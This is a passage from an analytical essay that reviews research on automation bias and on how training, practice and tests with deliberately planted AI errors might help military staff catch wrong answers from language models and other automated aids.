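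Trained pupils accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent for untrained pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for untrained pupils. They also scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20). But they accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts too, and the researchers couldn't show that they had become better at telling good prompts from bad. Attendance depended on the school timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability. In addition, 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test.

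Many courses are judged by how people feel afterwards, which is a poor substitute for testing their judgement. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because both groups' material discussed AI's limits. Neither result shows whether anyone could spot a false answer. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes didn't reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did.

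Doctors with twenty hours of AI training still did worse when a language model gave them bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Their training had covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The doctors diagnosed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases.

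After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points across all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the average drop in those cases was 28 points. But all the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done much worse.

### Teaching particular weaknesses

Warnings about particular weaknesses might be more useful than a general warning, because people would know when to be careful. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, which kinds of question an older model tended to get right and wrong. Before and after the lesson, participants said which exam questions they would use the model for.

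Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating its failures. However, they saw the same questions both times and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Accuracy rose from 13 to 87 per cent on questions about global facts but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios. People seem to have applied some of the descriptions to questions they didn't fit.

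An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions and found that teaching people the descriptions didn't make them more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues reply that someone may correctly predict that the model will fail and still be unable to answer the question herself. That is a fair defence of the lesson, but it still leaves an officer in this position without an answer.

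Stringham and colleagues also propose a way to decide which weaknesses are worth teaching. Suppose a model gets *W* questions wrong in total, and on one kind of question it gets *w* wrong and *c* right. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{w}{W},\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{w}{c}.$$

A warning is most useful when its coverage and error ratio are both high. If coverage is low, the warning prevents few errors, and if the error ratio is low, people who heed it mostly avoid right answers. The researchers set a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three when the warning applies.

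In a set of school mathematics problems, five kinds met that threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. Only one kind met it for the stronger GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2 per cent of that model's errors. Both models are old, but if the trend holds, better models will leave instructors with fewer obvious weaknesses to teach. A list of weaknesses also goes out of date when the software changes, and the Pentagon wants users to have new models within 30 days of release. An officer who has memorised last year's list may be like the people with slight knowledge of AI in the nine-country aircraft survey, who were the most likely to follow its wrong advice.

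### Letting people see the system fail

Letting people see a system fail has much more effect than telling them it can fail. The Berlin psychologists J. Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues showed this in two experiments published in 2008, each with 24 participants. Participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, helped by software that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. In one experiment, some participants received false diagnoses during training. They later checked the software's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it might fail.

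In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained people with missed alarms instead. They warned all participants to cross-check the software, but for about half of them it also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. In the 100-minute test, the software handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only been warned, 80 per cent failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen missed alarms. When the software missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, so the first group seems to have learned much the same lesson from a single failure in the test.

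The training didn't protect participants against false diagnoses. When the software misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the test, 74 per cent of participants ordered the wrong repair, with hardly any difference between the groups. A fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong, but didn't draw the right conclusion.

People apparently learned to distrust the function that had failed, not the software as a whole. Staff who have practised only on invented citations may therefore still not notice when an answer leaves out a washed-out road. Instructors would need to include each kind of error they want staff to catch, such as a correct load limit for the wrong bridge or an unsupported link between two authentic documents.

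*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that experts suffer from it too. Even if training can't prevent the bias entirely, the fall from 80 to 18 per cent suggests that it can reduce errors of omission, although the groups were tiny and the test came soon after the training.

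In the nearest test with a language model, by Jones and colleagues, four wrong answers made students much warier of a fifth, but only if they learned that the four were wrong. An instructor who plants errors therefore has to reveal them afterwards, including the ones nobody noticed. The fifth answer was always wrong, so a student who had learned to reject everything would have got a perfect score, and the experiment doesn't show that the students became better judges.

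### Making questions a habit

Some courses teach a fixed set of questions instead of facts about AI. A doctoral dissertation on military cyber-intelligence compared three such methods with a control in an experiment on 156 people. One method had people question the AI's conclusion as an opponent would, another had them generate alternative scenarios, and the third gave them aids for reasoning about probability. Participants worked with intercepted signals, satellite imagery or open sources, and the material varied in ambiguity.

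Adversarial questioning worked best. It raised decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control condition, and it helped most when the material was highly ambiguous. An effect of this size (1.3 standard deviations) is very large for such a simple method, and with about 39 people in each condition it may be an overestimate. The dissertation is on Zenodo, which accepts work without journal peer review, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

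Accuracy also combines both kinds of error, so the 13 points don't show whether participants rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Nor do they show whether people would still ask the questions a month later without prompting. The result gives an armed force good reason to run a larger trial, but not yet to build a course around it.

Training may also preserve judgement better when the AI asks questions instead of giving answers. MIT News describes research in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15 per cent worse at detecting fake news without it. Systems that asked questions helped people learn more than systems that gave answers. A training version of a staff assistant could ask a student which survey she would open and how she would know it was for the right bridge, instead of telling her that the bridge takes 70 tonnes.

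### Practising without the system

Skill gives people some protection against bad advice, but even experts can be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

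Experience can also lead people to override correct AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), with three of the presentation formats tested, professional tutors went wrong despite a correct suggestion more often than members of the public did. Practising without AI helps people judge the work, but it doesn't teach them how good the system is.

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, because autopilots fly most of a typical flight. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Since 2019 it has required simulator training in manually flown departures and arrivals and in flying without reliable airspeed readings.

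Training should include practice in thinking as well as in manual skills. In a 2014 study, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. A staff officer who types an order by hand is practising something like the pilots' manual skills. To practise the thinking, she would have to estimate when a convoy will arrive and then check whether she was right.

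Practice without AI has military precedents. The US Naval Academy, for example, resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015 after years of relying on satellites. Kuennen suggests building AI failures into large exercises, where commanders would face the moral as well as tactical problems that result. Neither he nor Delaporte, who also favours practice without AI, reports a measured effect.

Switching the system off prepares people to work without its advice, but not to notice when the advice is wrong. In an experiment with a process-control simulation, researchers gave participants a run of perfect advice and then either removed the advice or made it wrong. Participants who lost the advice became slower and somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When the system is off, staff at least know that they have to do the work themselves. An exercise should therefore include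 a period in which the system is running but sometimes gives wrong advice, without anyone announcing when.

### Overruling advice under pressure

Someone who can find an error in a classroom may miss it, or stay silent about it, at four in the morning. Stress-exposure training addresses the first problem in three steps. Trainees learn how stress affects them, practise ways to cope with it, and then do the real task while instructors gradually add noise, time pressure or extra work. A 1996 meta-analysis of 37 studies found that a closely related method, stress inoculation, reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. In a 2001 experiment, James Driskell and colleagues found that the benefit carried over to a new task and a new source of stress.

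This gives some reason to hope that stress training would transfer to work with AI. Time pressure made Shaw and Nave's participants much worse at replacing a wrong answer with the right one, and the training might improve that ability in people who already know the subject. It can't teach them which answers are wrong, and nobody appears to have tested it with a language model.

Trainers also cannot assume that tired people always check less. In a 2011 experiment with a simulated control task, Manzey and two colleagues found that participants who had lost sleep were more careful with an automated aid than rested ones, perhaps because they knew they were tired and compensated. But a night in a laboratory is much easier than a week in the field, so the finding may not hold there. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, wants the Army to test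 soldiers with AI at its combat training centres, varying their sleep, stress and tempo and how the system presents its output.

Training in speaking up comes from aviation too. In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was preoccupied with a landing-gear problem. His crew had mentioned the fuel but hadn't insisted. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which teaches juniors to state a concern plainly and repeat it more forcefully, and teaches captains to invite such concerns. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. They found that it generally improved attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, but couldn't establish that it made flying safer.

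Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce errors when people work with automation. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many automation-bias errors as people working alone. Explicit training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Hay also describes NASA experiments in which crews with automated checklists talked less before deciding and followed incorrect cues more often than crews with paper ones.

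Crew training should transfer best when a junior officer has to challenge a superior who trusts the machine. She can say that the plan depends on a bridge nobody has checked, and repeat the point if the colonel moves on. The training transfers poorly to a conversation with the system itself. A captain who hears a concern may know something relevant or change course, but a chatbot can produce a fluent reply to any objection without consulting new evidence. In a study by Kim and colleagues, people who questioned ChatGPT rarely changed their answers. A course should teach staff to take their doubts to a source or a colleague.

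An officer's willingness to overrule an AI also depends on what happens afterwards. Hay points out that a commander who trusts his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI and is wrong can say he used the best tool available. Assertiveness training will not outweigh this if officers see careers end over mistaken overrides but never over mistakenly following the AI. To prevent this, superiors would have to judge both choices by the evidence the officer had at the time.

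### Testing with planted errors

Armed forces could test which training works by planting known errors among an AI system's correct answers and recording how staff respond to each answer. Airport security already does something similar. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught the planted image.

The test has to include right answers and count how many of them people reject, because the total number of rejections can make mistakes look like independent judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, but the advice was correct in more than two-thirds of those cases (20.8 per cent of all trials). Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing faulty drafts with sound ones and scoring wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

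Suppose a staff college tests officers before one of two courses, just after it and six months later. Each time, they judge 100 AI answers to new questions, and 20 of the answers are wrong. One course repeats that AI can't be trusted, and the other teaches officers to open a source that the system didn't supply. The results below are invented.

| Course and time of test | Errors caught, of 20 | Right answers rejected, of 80 | Wrong decisions, of 100 |
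|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion: before | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Suspicion: just after | 14 | 28 | 34 |
| Suspicion: six months later | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Checking: before | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Checking: just after | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| Checking: six months later | 11 | 4 | 13 |

The suspicion course raised the share of errors caught just after training from 40 to 70 per cent, but it also raised false overrides from 5 to 35 per cent and more than doubled the number of wrong decisions. It ranks first if the college counts only the errors caught just after training, but an officer who rejected every answer would score 100 per cent on that measure.

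Suspicion could still be worthwhile if accepting an error does enough harm. In the test just after the course, officers caught six more errors but rejected 24 more right answers, so the course reduces harm only if accepting an error is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right answer. This threshold is higher if the system is right more often in real work than in the test. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, 1,000 answers contain 50 errors. The officers would catch 15 more of these but reject 285 more right answers, so accepting an error would have to be more than 19 times as bad.

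This is why a college shouldn't generalise from a test with far more errors than its staff normally see. But it can't plant too few either, because chance would then affect each score too much. An officer who catches 40 per cent of errors in the long run could easily score from 20 to 60 per cent on a test with 20 errors. The results are therefore better for comparing courses than for ranking individuals, unless each officer takes several tests.

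A randomly chosen group should take the tests without the course, because people may improve just from being tested. Officers should also be able to answer "I would look this up", since sending a doubtful answer to someone who can check it is often the right decision. Officers will probably be more alert in an announced test than in their daily work, so some planted errors should appear in routine exercises. Errors should be planted in live work only if someone can be certain of removing every one before anyone acts on it.

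Retesting after several months is the part researchers most often leave out. Clerc and colleagues waited two days, and Puppart and Aru tested students immediately after they read the text.

### What armed forces now require

American rules require more training for people who operate autonomous weapons than for people who consult a chatbot. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires training that helps operators and commanders understand a system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. The non-binding 2023 political declaration has a similar aim for decision-support systems.

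According to Kuennen, the Pentagon's 2020 education strategy was meant to help most personnel understand AI's ethical issues and comply with the regulations. He considers click-through computer courses inadequate for this and recommends open discussion, hands-on practice and regular reminders of the department's ethical principles. The defence policy act for 2026 added AI to the annual cybersecurity course, but a cybersecurity lesson may not teach staff to judge an AI's answer about, for example, a load limit. When the department launched GenAI.mil, it offered free training that it said would build staff's confidence in using AI. Confidence is useful to people who avoid a good tool, but the experiments suggest that many users already have too much.

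No public rule appears to require the portal's users to show that they can catch a wrong answer. The cyber-intelligence dissertation reports a search of 30 government oversight documents, only two of which explicitly discussed automation bias.

Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on military transformation, said forces must be able to critique what AI shows them and make sure it doesn't fool them. But Washington Technology, which reported his remarks in March 2026, found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to preserve its users' judgement. It also reported that Anthropic had worried about people using its models without the training to evaluate their output.

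Measuring this would cost little compared with buying the software. Giving a 20-minute planted-error test to 2,000 randomly chosen Pentagon users would take about 670 hours of staff time. Repeating the test after a course and again six months later would triple that, to roughly one person's working year.
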